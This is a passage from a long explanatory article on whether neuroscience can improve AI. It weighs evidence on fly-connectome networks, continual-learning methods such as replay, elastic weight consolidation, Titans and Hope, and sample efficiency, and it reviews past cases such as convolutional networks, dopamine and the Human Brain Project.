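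According to the paper's abstract, the real wiring is more accurate than random wiring of the same total length, but one of the controls contradicts this. Correig-Fraga and colleagues removed connections from the freely rewired network until its total wiring was as short as the fly's, and it still scored higher than the real wiring. The real wiring scored higher only against controls that also matched its distribution of connection lengths. They made one random network of each kind, so chance may have affected the smaller differences.

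Even so, anyone who copies a brain may also copy compromises that AI does not need. Some of the fly's wiring may exist to keep axons short, but a network that runs as software on a GPU has no axons. Wiring length could matter again on a neuromorphic chip, where signals travel physical distances between neurons.

### Results against the fly

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) shows how easily a weak control can produce a false advantage. Dhiman used the fly visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues, which has 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections. At first the real wiring looked much better than a random network, with an error of 0.514 against 0.698 after five training steps. But both networks had started from weights already trained on the real wiring. When Dhiman started both from the same random weights, the gap disappeared. The real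 wiring still had slightly lower activity, which might have saved energy in a suitable chip, but this advantage also disappeared when the random network preserved each neuron's number of inputs and outputs.

This is good evidence about method but weaker evidence about flies, because Dhiman trained the networks for only five or ten steps, and an advantage may take longer to appear. His rewired controls were also only partly randomized. Each one underwent 250,000 swaps, which can move at most 500,000 of the 1.5 million connections, so at least two-thirds of the fly's wiring stayed in place, compared with only 0.6% in the KAIST controls.

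A result from the fly's compass, a small circuit that tracks which way the animal is facing, is harder to dismiss because the circuit evolved for the job being tested. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Yad, who trained a model of 434 neurons from this circuit. When the model had to hold a heading, the real wiring did better than 24 of 30 rewired controls, too few to rule out luck. When it had to update the heading as the fly turned, all 30 controls did better than the real wiring. However, the turning signal was sent equally to all the neurons that shift the compass, and the real circuit may depend on receiving different signals on its left and right sides.

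Other researchers have used connectomes as reservoirs, fixed networks from which only a final layer learns to read. Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026), in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, examined human brain maps, which show connections between 83 or 90 regions instead of single neurons. Studies of this kind usually report how far the real network's score lies above the average rewired one:

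z = (real score − average rewired score) ÷ standard deviation of the rewired scores

Bertamini and colleagues point out that ordinary rewiring moves the connections and also changes which ones are strong. To separate the two effects, they kept the real connections, shuffled only their strengths many times, and used the average score from these shuffles in place of the real score. In 200 adults, the average z fell from 0.98 to 0.70, so 28% of the apparent advantage came from where the strong connections were. With two other common kinds of control, the proportions were 56% and 75%.

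A wiring advantage remained, and it was larger in 524 newborns, with an average z of 2.28. But a network generated by a simple mathematical recipe did as well or better when it had the same size and weights, so an engineer could have got the same benefit without a brain scan. In that network, most units connect to their neighbours and a few have long-distance shortcuts.

Another problem comes from a routine adjustment. Reservoirs work well only if activity neither dies out nor grows without limit, so researchers multiply all the weights by

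target strength ÷ original strength

where strength means the spectral radius, a measure of how much a network amplifies its own activity. If a real network has an original strength of 20, a shuffled version has 10, and the target for both is 1, the shuffled network ends up with weights twice as large relative to their starting values. A difference in scores may then reflect this rescaling as well as the wiring. Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, found this in the 297-neuron connectome of a roundworm. The worm's wiring gave fairly steady results across 96 combinations of settings, which could save developers some tuning. Variants that performed better were also more sensitive to the settings, and both tendencies were closely linked to the rescaling.

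On balance, the KAIST result is the best evidence that a fly's wiring can help with tasks the fly never evolved for, because it combines full training, thorough shuffling and many controls. It needs repeating in another laboratory and on harder tasks, with controls that show which features of the wiring matter.

### Few parameters can still mean a lot of computation

Li and colleagues took general ideas from the fly's visual system instead of copying its connections. FlyVision, the network at the centre of their ConnectomeX project, processes brighter and darker parts of an image in separate channels, as the fly does. It then passes the signals through repeated loops in which groups of units influence one another. Li and colleagues compared FlyVision with ResNet18 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and on chest X-rays in four categories.

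| Test | Network | Parameters | Operations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | FlyVision Base | 1.8 million | 6.6 billion | 60.8% |
| ImageNet | FlyVision Large | 3.7 million | 14.8 billion | 66.3% |
| ImageNet | ResNet18 | 11.7 million | 3.6 billion | 69.3% |
| Chest X-rays | FlyVision Base | 1.3 million | 1.3 billion | 92.6% |
| Chest X-rays | FlyVision Large | 3.0 million | 2.8 billion | 92.8% |
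| Chest X-rays | ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 3.6 billion | 91.6% |

On ImageNet, FlyVision Large had less than a third of ResNet18's parameters but needed four times as many operations, and it was less accurate. The number of parameters shows how much a network has to store. The amount of computation also depends on how often the network uses each parameter:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × average number of uses

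The formula includes a factor of 2 because each use of a weight involves a multiplication and an addition. Image networks use the same weights at many places in a picture. For example, a layer that combines 64 channels over patches of 3 by 3 pixels has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. If it covers a grid of 56 by 56 positions, it uses each weight 3,136 times and performs about 116 million multiplications. Running the layer a second time in a loop doubles both numbers without adding parameters. By this formula, FlyVision Base used each parameter about 1,800 times per ImageNet photograph, and ResNet18 about 155 times.

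For the X-ray tests, Li and colleagues started FlyVision with the weights it had learned from ImageNet but ran it on a coarser grid and with fewer loops. This cut its computation to about a fifth. FlyVision then needed less computation than ResNet18 and was slightly more accurate. Li and colleagues did not test a version with shuffled or altered fly features, so these gains may come from ordinary engineering choices.

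Loops also take a lot of computation in networks that copy a connectome directly. The KAIST network uses each of its 25.6 million connections 64 times to add two numbers, or about 1.6 billion multiplications. The model of Lappalainen and colleagues has only 734 trainable parameters because many connections share parameters, but a computer still has to process 1.5 million connections at every step.

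Using fewer parameters saves memory and can reduce the energy a chip uses to fetch weights. Whether this outweighs the extra arithmetic depends on the hardware and has to be measured. Dhiman's study comes closest to such a measurement for real and rewired wiring, because he timed both. Five training steps took an average of 123 seconds with the fly's wiring, about 8% less than the 133 seconds with the rewired controls.

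## Learning after training, and learning from less data

The networks built from a fly's wiring learn during training and then stop, as nearly all LLMs do. Flourish wants Cortex AI to keep learning while people use it, an ability AI researchers call continual learning. It also wants better sample efficiency, meaning that the model would learn more from the same amount of data. A company could achieve either without the other. For example, a model could keep learning after release but still need trillions of words of training text first.

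### Why LLMs stop learning

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, compares an LLM to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form lasting new ones. Likewise, an LLM's current conversation does not change its weights.

Developers could keep training a model after release, but they have good reasons not to do so continuously. New training can damage old skills. Developers also test a fixed version before releasing it, and those tests would go out of date if every conversation changed the model. Users could also teach the model falsehoods. Giving users separate weights would cost more, because batching saves energy only if all users share the same weights.

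The simplest substitute for learning is the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. A transformer's record of earlier tokens grows with every new token, so developers set a maximum length, and anything older drops out, as Irie and Gershman explain in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025).

Retrieval gets around this limit by searching a collection of documents and pasting the relevant passages into the context. It works well for facts, but the model doesn't get better at using them. A retrieved grammar book may help the model translate a sentence, but it will need the same pages again next time.

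Stored notes work in a similar way. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. Such notes can carry information from one conversation to the next without changing the weights.

Fine-tuning does change the weights, by training the model further on new data. The usual method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights, although the same model can run in 4 gigabytes. A cheaper method leaves the original weights W alone and trains a small adapter:

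W′ = W + B × A

If W is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, it contains 16.8 million weights. B and A can be 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, with 65,536 weights between them. The founders of the startup Engram say in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that it trains adapters of this and other kinds on each customer team's documents and interactions. Adapters also let users share the large original weights, so the GPU keeps most of its energy saving.

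### What Flourish says it is building

SiliconANGLE says Flourish's hippocampus-inspired memory system will reduce the data needed to train a model, while i-SCOOP says it will let models keep learning without expensive retraining. The company may intend both, but the two goals need different tests, and it had published neither kind of test by early December 2026.

Other AI projects have borrowed from the hippocampus, with very different designs. *Hippo* (2026) applies hippocampal replay to AI agents without training the model. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) describes a language model with a hippocampus-like store, which queues surprising items during training and saves them when the weights update. The model discards whatever is still in the queue when it switches to evaluation, so a hippocampus-inspired memory does not necessarily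 learn while people are using it.

### Catastrophic forgetting in a memory of two numbers

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a network trains on new data. A memory that consists of only two numbers, m₁ and m₂, is enough to show it. To look something up, we present a key, also two numbers, and calculate

reading = m₁k₁ + m₂k₂

To store a value, we find the error and correct the memory in the direction of the key:

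new memory = old memory + (wanted value − current reading) × key

This makes the reading exactly right if the key has length 1, as all the keys here do.

The memory starts at (0, 0). Storing the value 1 under the key (1, 0) changes it to (1, 0), and the reading for that key is 1. Next we want the value −1 under the key (0.6, 0.8). The current reading there is 0.6, so the error is −1.6, and the correction gives

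(1, 0) − 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.04, −1.28)

The new key now returns 0.024 − 1.024 = −1, as it should. But the old key returns 0.04 instead of 1, so the memory has lost almost all of the first item.

The update changes the old reading by the error times the overlap between the two keys. The overlap is the sum of the products of their matching entries, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the old reading changes by −1.6 × 0.6 = −0.96. If the new key had been (0, 1), at right angles to the old one, the overlap would have been zero. The memory would have become (1, −1), and both readings would have been correct.

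Two numbers are enough to store both items, since the memory (1, −2) gives 1 for the old key and 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 for the overlapping one. The forgetting happened because the correction took account of only the newest item and so missed this solution. Training an LLM on new text has the same weakness on a much larger scale.

### Why the brain may have two learning systems

Keys at right angles prevent forgetting, but they also prevent generalisation. Before the correction, the memory read 0.6 for the second key, although it had stored nothing there. That guess came from the key's similarity to the first one, and in another case it might have been a good one. Someone who knows that robins lay eggs can guess that an unfamiliar bird does too. With keys at right angles, the memory would have read zero, because nothing stored under the first key would carry over to the second.

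In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain handles this conflict with two systems. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus quickly stores individual episodes in distinct codes. The cortex learns slowly and uses overlapping codes, which capture what many episodes have in common. The hippocampus later replays its episodes to the cortex, mixed with older ones, so that the cortex can absorb them without losing what it has already learned.

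Sparse activity is one way to keep the codes distinct. Suppose each episode activates a random 2% of the neurons in a region. Any two episodes then share about 2% of their active neurons, so their keys overlap by about 0.02 instead of 0.6. Storing −1 under the second key would lower the first reading only from 1 to about 0.98.

Amnesia gives the theory some support. After surgeons removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of events. He kept many memories from long before the operation, as one would expect if the cortex had already absorbed them. Behrouz and colleagues also cite recordings that show the hippocampus repeating recent patterns of activity in time with slow rhythms in the cortex.

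The theory is more specific than the "core algorithm" Flourish is looking for, and engineers can already build versions of it. But they don't know how the brain decides which memories to replay, how often to replay them and which synapses to change. Flourish's biological experiments could help answer those questions.

### Replay and penalties

Replay in AI mixes stored old examples into the new training data. If r is the share of old examples, the network tries to reduce

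(1 − r) × error on new data + r × error on stored old data

In the two-number memory, replay means correcting the memory for the old item, then for the new one, and repeating. The old key returns 0.65 after the first round, 0.88 after the second and 0.96 after the third, while the new key returns −1 after every round. Each round removes 64% of the remaining error, and the memory approaches (1, −2), the solution that fits both items.

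Replay is simple and usually effective, but it requires storing the old data and processing it again. If half of the examples are old, learning from each new one takes twice as much computation. A phone cannot hold the trillions of words used to train an LLM, so Flourish's consumer model would need a small, well-chosen sample or a way to generate its own training examples.

Penalties protect old skills without keeping the data. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, estimates how important each weight is to earlier tasks and discourages changes to the important ones. The network tries to reduce

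error on new data + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is a weight's value after the old task, Fᵢ is its estimated importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-number memory, the old key (1, 0) uses only the first number. The penalty holds that number at 1 and leaves the second free to move to −2, so the memory keeps both items.

The method works less well when old skills are spread over many weights. If the old key had been (0.6, 0.8), both numbers would matter and the penalty would discourage changing either. Yet adding (0.8, −0.6) to the memory would leave the old reading unchanged, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Because the penalty applies to each weight separately, it blocks harmless combinations of changes. After many tasks, most weights matter to at least one of them, and the network has little freedom left to learn.

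Rich Sutton, a pioneer of trial-and-error learning in AI, is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. He has a commercial interest in this because he co-founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that learn continuously. The published algorithm mainly addresses a different problem, which is that networks trained for a long time gradually lose their ability to learn anything new. Continual backprop restores that ability by resetting a few little-used units, but this does not by itself protect what the other units have learned.

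### Fast weights

Another approach gives the network a second set of weights, which Irie and Gershman call fast weights, that change as it reads. Ordinary training sets the main, or slow, weights, which then stay fixed and determine what the network writes into the fast ones. The fast weights serve as a short-term memory that, unlike a transformer's record of earlier tokens, does not grow with the length of the text.

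The simplest way to update the fast weights W is to add each value v under its key k:

W ← W + v × kᵀ

The superscript ᵀ turns the column k into a row, so the product is a grid of the same shape as W. The rule is a form of Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that a connection strengthens when one neuron helps make another fire. The change it makes does not depend on what the memory already contains. With the two items from the earlier example, the rule produces (0.4, −0.8), which gives 0.4 for the old key and −0.4 for the new one, when both should be more than twice as large in magnitude.

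The delta rule corrects the error instead:

W ← W + η × (v − W × k) × kᵀ

This is the rule from the two-number example, with the learning rate η set to 1. It stores the newest item exactly but may overwrite an older one. With a smaller η, each new item changes older ones less but is stored less exactly. Fast weights therefore make learning quick but don't prevent forgetting, and a fixed-size memory has to lose some information if the text is long enough.

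### Titans and Nested Learning

Google's *Titans* (2025) replaces the grid of fast weights with a small neural network that trains while the model is in use, which researchers call learning at test time. The design combines this long-term memory with attention over a short window of recent text, and with a set of fixed parameters for knowledge about the task. The memory M learns to give the right value v for each key k, and it changes most when its answer is badly wrong:

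Sₜ = η × Sₜ₋₁ − θ × gradient of (M(kₜ) − vₜ)²

Mₜ = (1 − α) × Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The gradient shows how to change the memory's weights and is larger when the input is more surprising. S carries some of that surprise over to the following tokens, because what comes just after a surprising event may also be worth storing. The factor α makes old content fade. The model can vary η, θ and α from one token to the next.

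Google did not release code for Titans, and *Titans Revisited* (2025), which reports an attempt to rebuild it, found that the original paper left several design choices unclear. This made the results hard to reproduce.

Behrouz and colleagues extended the idea in a model called Hope. Its memory also learns to adjust how it learns, for example by setting its own learning rates. A chain of blocks that update at different intervals follows this memory. The fast blocks adapt and forget quickly, while the slow ones hold more lasting knowledge. The brain's rhythms, which range from less than one cycle a second to more than a hundred, inspired this design.

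They trained models of two sizes from scratch, on 30 billion and 100 billion tokens, and tested them on common-sense reasoning and language. In a separate test, models trained on about 50 billion tokens had to find a long random code hidden in a 16,000-token text.

| Model | Average score, 760 million parameters | Average score, 1.3 billion parameters | Finding a hidden code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 50.1% | 53.4% | 40.8% |
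| Titans | 51.7% | 56.8% | 21.2% |
| Hope | 52.3% | 58.0% | 24.8% |

Hope had the best averages, and its lead over the transformer grew with size. But the transformer was much better at finding the code, because it keeps a record of every token while Titans and Hope compress what they have read. Compression keeps the gist of a text but loses exact details such as a random code.

Hope maintained its performance on much longer texts, up to 10 million tokens, while large models including GPT-4 failed at around 128,000 to 256,000. This comparison favours Hope because it had extra training on the task and the large models had none. Behrouz and colleagues acknowledge that small models, including Hope, can do much worse without that training.

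For continual learning, the researchers adapted two existing Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. In one test, the models had to sort short texts into categories that were introduced in stages. One dataset had 77 kinds of customer question for a bank, and another had 150 kinds of request to an assistant. Hope was more accurate than elastic weight consolidation, and more accurate than the same Llama models given the same extra training without adaptable blocks.

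In another test, the models had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context and translate them into English. Ordinary Llama managed each language separately, but its scores fell sharply when it learned one after the other. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched ordinary Llama's single-language scores. This result is the most relevant to Flourish because the test measures what a model retains after learning something else.

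Learning two languages in sequence is still far from learning through months of daily use. *ATLAS* (2025), another paper on this kind of memory, uses "test time memorization" as its preferred term because what the model picks up does not normally carry over once the memory is cleared. A company could save each user's memory instead, but it would then have to show that the memory stayed reliable after thousands of conversations.

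Hope also leaves out the later replay of memories between hippocampus and cortex, which the comparison with amnesia might lead readers to expect. Behrouz and colleagues model only the earlier stage, the rapid strengthening of new memories, although they consider replay at least as important.

### The Dragon Hatchling

The company Pathway drew on the brain more directly. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, describe a language model as a network of neurons whose connections change as it reads. It has fixed weights from training and a second set, σ, that follows Hebb's rule. If neuron i is active and neuron j then fires, the connection between them grows by the product of their activities:

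σ(i, j) ← σ(i, j) + Y(i) × X(j)

Only about 5% of the neurons are active at a time, and individual connections can come to represent a recognisable concept. One connection strengthened whenever a text mentioned a currency, including "British Pound" in English and "livre sterling" in French.

Pathway tested Dragon Hatchling models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on language and translation. They performed about as well as transformers of the same size trained on the same data. Those transformers used the design of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, so this result doesn't show that the Dragon Hatchling could match current LLMs. The version Pathway trained is also less like a brain than the theoretical version. To run well on GPUs, it stores its changing state at the neurons instead of at each connection, and the neurons communicate through a kind of shared broadcast.

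Kosowski and colleagues propose that the model explains how the brain reasons over a span of minutes. They do not explain how information moves into long-term memory, which they expect to matter after 1,000 to 10,000 tokens.

One of their experiments tested further training without such a transfer. They trained a model with 19 million parameters to translate between English and Spanish, then trained one copy further on French and another on Portuguese. The table gives each model's average prediction error on Spanish (lower is better).

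| Task | Before | After French | After Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 0.35 | 2.57 | 1.79 |
| Spanish to English | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

An error of 0.35 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 70%, and an error of 2.57 means about 8%. The original model's error on translating into French, which it had never learned, was 2.21, so French training left it about as bad at writing Spanish as if it had never been trained on Spanish. Translation into English worsened much less, probably because the new task also required writing English.

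The researchers then joined the French and Portuguese copies into one larger model. It could translate all three languages into English but mixed them up when writing in them. A little training on all the language pairs together fixed this, but that amounts to replay. The model's fast weights had not protected the slow ones, and it still needed the old data.

### How many words does a child need?

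Children hear roughly 2 million to 7 million words a year, so a 13-year-old has heard at most about 100 million. Meta trained Llama 3, the model that Google adapted for Hope, on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

i-SCOOP makes the contrast even larger by saying that a child learns language from a few hundred thousand utterances. At five words each, 300,000 utterances would contain only 1.5 million words, less than most children hear in a year.

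In the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on an amount of text closer to the amount of language a child encounters. Entrants can use up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder category. The tests include choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The best models have done well on grammar, in some cases rivalling models trained on far more text.

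Many entrants in the first year tried to imitate childhood by presenting simple text before complex text, but most gained little from it. Changes to the network's design and training worked better. In 2024, entries that used more computation, often by training on the same text many times, also tended to score higher. The organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text in 2025, because no child hears every sentence hundreds of times.

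The gap between 100 million and 11 trillion words also overstates how inefficient LLMs are, because a 13-year-old cannot write software or answer questions about tax law in 20 languages. A fair measure of sample efficiency compares how much data two learners need to reach the same ability. BabyLM suggests that LLMs need most of their text for knowledge and skills beyond basic grammar.

Better sample efficiency would still be very valuable. DeepMind researchers estimated in 2022 that a language model's prediction error roughly follows

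error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. E is the part of the error that no amount of training can remove. They estimated β at about 0.28, so halving the last term requires about 12 times as much data. A method that made a model 12 times as sample-efficient would have the same effect without any new text.

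### Senses, bodies and evolved brains

Counting only words leaves out most of what a child takes in. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre carried one byte a second for 12 waking hours a day, a child would receive about 126 trillion bytes through both eyes by age four. Llama 3's training text, at about four bytes per token, came to 60 trillion bytes. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has used a similar calculation to argue that children do not really learn from less data.

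However, much of what the eyes send to the brain is repetitive, and children born blind usually learn to speak well, so vision cannot be the main reason that children need so few words. BabyLM has also had a category for models that learn from pictures as well as text, and in 2024 no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. Either pictures add little to language learning or researchers have not found out how to use them.

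Having a body may matter more. Children can drop a cup to see what happens, or ask what a word means and get an answer suited to what they already know. An LLM is initially trained on text that somebody else selected. Developers now follow this with training in which models attempt tasks and receive feedback, which narrows the difference, but a child gets this kind of feedback from birth.

Children also start with brains that evolution has shaped. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which holds two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. The brain has 100 trillion synapses, or 17,000 for every bit in the genome. The genome therefore cannot specify the strength of each connection, although it has plenty of room for rules about which kinds of cells connect and how they learn.

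This helps Flourish's case. If such rules explain much of a child's efficiency, researchers might find them in brain tissue and copy them. The KAIST results with fly wiring give a small reason for hope. But a better map of the cortex would not supply the advantage if it comes mainly from acting in the world and getting answers.

### Flapping Airplanes

Ben Spector, his brother Asher and Aidan Smith founded Flapping Airplanes, the San Francisco lab that has raised more money than Flourish to train AI on less data. According to Stanciuc, Asher Spector expects demand for AI to outgrow the supply of both chips and data.

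The lab is also writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's GPUs. Spector said getting even 10% more out of each chip would be very valuable. That goal is much easier than learning from as little data as a child does, and the lab could achieve it without improving sample efficiency. The lab plans to sell its technology to other AI companies but had no product in October.

Flapping Airplanes can try a new training method on a small model and compare it with existing ones almost immediately. Flourish plans to find its methods in the cortex, so some of its ideas will need years of microscopy and biological experiments before they can be tested this way.

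## Whether neuroscience has improved AI

Flourish can justify years of microscopy only if studying brains yields ideas that AI researchers would not find by themselves. Neuroscience has supplied such ideas before. One of the most basic is that a network learns by changing the strength of its connections, which The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* traces to early work on synapses. However, the best-known later examples vary a lot in how much they drew on the brain.

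### Visual cortex and convolutional networks

In 1959 and 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to a bar or edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Others, which they called complex cells, also responded to a particular angle, but anywhere within a small area. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle in slightly different places.

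Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into a computer model, the neocognitron, in 1980. It alternates layers that detect patterns with layers that tolerate small shifts in position, so later layers can recognise larger shapes wherever they appear.

Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs put the idea to practical use in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989). They trained a similar network with backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. The first layer has 12 groups of 64 units. Each unit takes input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and all the units in a group share the same 25 weights. The layer therefore needs 300 weights plus a constant for each of its 768 units, or 1,068 numbers, compared with 19,968 without sharing. After training on 7,291 digits from US mail, the network misread 5% of 2,007 new ones.

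Convolutional networks process an image in small patches, through successive layers, and can recognise an object when its position shifts. These features came from research on the cat's visual system. Engineers added backpropagation and exact weight sharing, which the brain has no known way of doing. Training the networks on GPUs with more than a million labelled photographs made them the standard method in computer vision after 2012.

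Hubel and Wiesel's research is the best example of neuroscience improving AI, but it took half a century to do so, and Flourish expects a breakthrough in five years. Hubel and Wiesel recorded how neurons responded, without a map of the synapses.

### Replay in game-playing agents

An AI agent that learns by trial and error can use each experience once and then discard it. In 1992, Long-Ji Lin of Carnegie Mellon University described agents that store their experiences and train on them repeatedly, mainly to learn faster from limited experience. He called this experience replay. Two years later, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that neurons in the hippocampus that fire together while a rat explores tend to fire together again while it sleeps.

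Replay became famous through *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), in which Google DeepMind trained agents to play 49 Atari games from the pixels and the score. The agent stored its last million experiences and trained on random batches of 32. Because consecutive frames look almost the same, random batches keep the network from adapting too closely to the last few seconds of play. In Breakout, the agent averaged 316.8 points with replay and 10.2 without it.

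The DeepMind paper cites the hippocampus as a parallel, but drawing random items from a list isn't much like hippocampal replay, which often follows the order of events. A later DeepMind method, which replayed surprising experiences more often, was closer to biology and beat random replay in 41 of the 49 games. Neuroscience probably encouraged researchers to take replay seriously, but they didn't need it to invent the technique.

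### Reward learning and dopamine

With dopamine, the main idea went from AI to neuroscience. In the 1980s, Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, partly from psychologists' theories of how animals learn to expect rewards. The method adjusts its predictions by an error:

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived and V is the total future reward the learner expects. (The full version counts distant rewards for less.)

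Suppose a monkey gets juice worth 1. If the juice is a surprise, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Once the monkey has learned that a light precedes the juice, the light raises its expectation from 0 to 1, so the error at the light is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Wolfram Schultz found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fired in a burst when the animals received unexpected juice. After the monkeys learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and they briefly went quiet if the juice did not come. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained these results with the temporal-difference error. In 2020, DeepMind also used an AI method to explain dopamine activity. The newer method predicts a range of possible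 rewards, and DeepMind used it to explain why some dopamine neurons in mice need a larger reward than others before they fire above their normal rate.

*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) credits both animal behaviour and neural activity with inspiring reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. Animal behaviour clearly did, but the dopamine explanation came after the algorithm. Schultz's recordings made sense because a precise theory already existed to compare them with. Data on the cortex's wiring may also need such a theory, so Flourish's decision to put AI researchers next to its neuroscientists is sensible. The AI researchers may need to test candidate algorithms against the data instead of waiting to find one in it.

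The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), a citation analysis by Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra, finds that neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, while much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts. If AI researchers still draw mainly on old neuroscience, Flourish can't assume that a new discovery about the cortex will quickly lead to a better model.

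### The Human Brain Project

The largest earlier attempt to copy the brain was the Human Brain Project, which ran from October 2013 to September 2023. Henry Markram, the Swiss-based neuroscientist who first led it, had said in 2009 that scientists could build a detailed simulation of the human brain within ten years. The project originally planned to spend about €1.2 billion but ended up with about €607 million, including €406 million from the European Union.

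In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project's narrow aims and its management. Many thought nobody knew enough about the brain to simulate it. A mediation report the next year supported much of the criticism. The project then changed its leadership and concentrated on tools for other researchers.

Blue Brain, a related Swiss project that Markram also led, had more success with simulation. In 2015 it published a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team inferred most of the connections from measurements of a small sample of cells. The model reproduced several patterns of activity seen in real tissue, but it did not learn to perform any task useful to AI developers.

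By 2023, the Human Brain Project had produced a detailed brain atlas, models to help plan epilepsy surgery, an online research platform and two neuromorphic machines. It had not simulated a human brain, and it had no visible influence on the LLMs companies built in the same decade.

Flourish has about as much money as the Human Brain Project had, and better brain maps to start from. It is also a single organisation, whereas the earlier project involved more than a hundred institutions. It aims to find principles instead of building a full simulation. But it faces the same basic problem, which is that researchers can copy a lot of biological detail without learning which details matter for computation.

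### Numenta's cortical columns

Numenta, a California company, has worked on an idea close to Flourish's since 2005. Its co-founder Jeff Hawkins, who earlier created the PalmPilot handheld computer, believes that all cortical columns run the same algorithm. Neuroscientists dispute whether columns exist as units. In Hawkins's theory, each column learns complete models of objects by combining sensory input with the location on the object that the input comes from. Thousands of columns then vote on what the object is.

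For example, a fingertip that feels a curved edge might be touching a cup, a bowl or a ball. If the finger moves and finds a handle, only the cup fits. Touching the cup with several fingers at once can identify it in fewer movements.

Numenta tested this with a simulation in *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure of the World* (2017). A single-column network learned to recognise hundreds of objects, each with tens of features, and networks with several columns needed fewer movements to recognise an object. But the program gave each column its location on the object, and working out that location is one of the hardest parts of the problem.

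Numenta's most practical result used only the general idea of sparsity and needed no new knowledge of cortical wiring. In 2021, its researchers reported that sparse networks, which have few connections and few active units, ran up to 100 times faster and with up to 100 times the energy efficiency on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange. This exceeds Flourish's twelvefold target, but the test used a small network that recognises spoken commands, and it needed special hardware arrangements.

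The column theory now has an open-source implementation called Monty. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes it as a first-generation system built from learning modules, each modelled on a column. The modules all communicate in the same way, so one that handles touch can work with one that handles vision.

*Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) tested Monty on recognising household objects and judging their orientation. Monty needed far fewer operations to learn than ordinary deep networks because it updates only what it has stored about the place it is sensing, while backpropagation adjusts weights throughout a network. It also compared well on the computation needed to recognise objects. Flourish wants this kind of efficiency, but the paper describes the research as at an early stage. Monty's design suits objects, which have fixed shapes and locations, but it is unknown whether the same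 method can handle language or software. After two decades of work on the cortex, Numenta has not produced a competitor to LLMs.

### The transformer's small debt to the brain

A decade ago, many AI researchers expected recurrent networks to handle language. These networks have feedback, as the brain does, which gives them a running memory of earlier input. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, and transformers then replaced recurrent networks in most language research.

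The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* explains how different the transformer is from a brain. The transformer has no internal clock or ongoing activity, and it marks each token with its position in the text instead of processing the tokens in order. It can compare all the tokens in a training text at once, which suits GPUs, whereas a recurrent network has to process the first 999 tokens before the thousandth.

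Recurrent networks are also harder to train, because error signals have to travel back through every step. If each step reduced a signal by 10%, 100 steps would shrink it to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of its original size, and the network could barely learn from early events. A transformer connects distant tokens directly, so the signal has a much shorter path.

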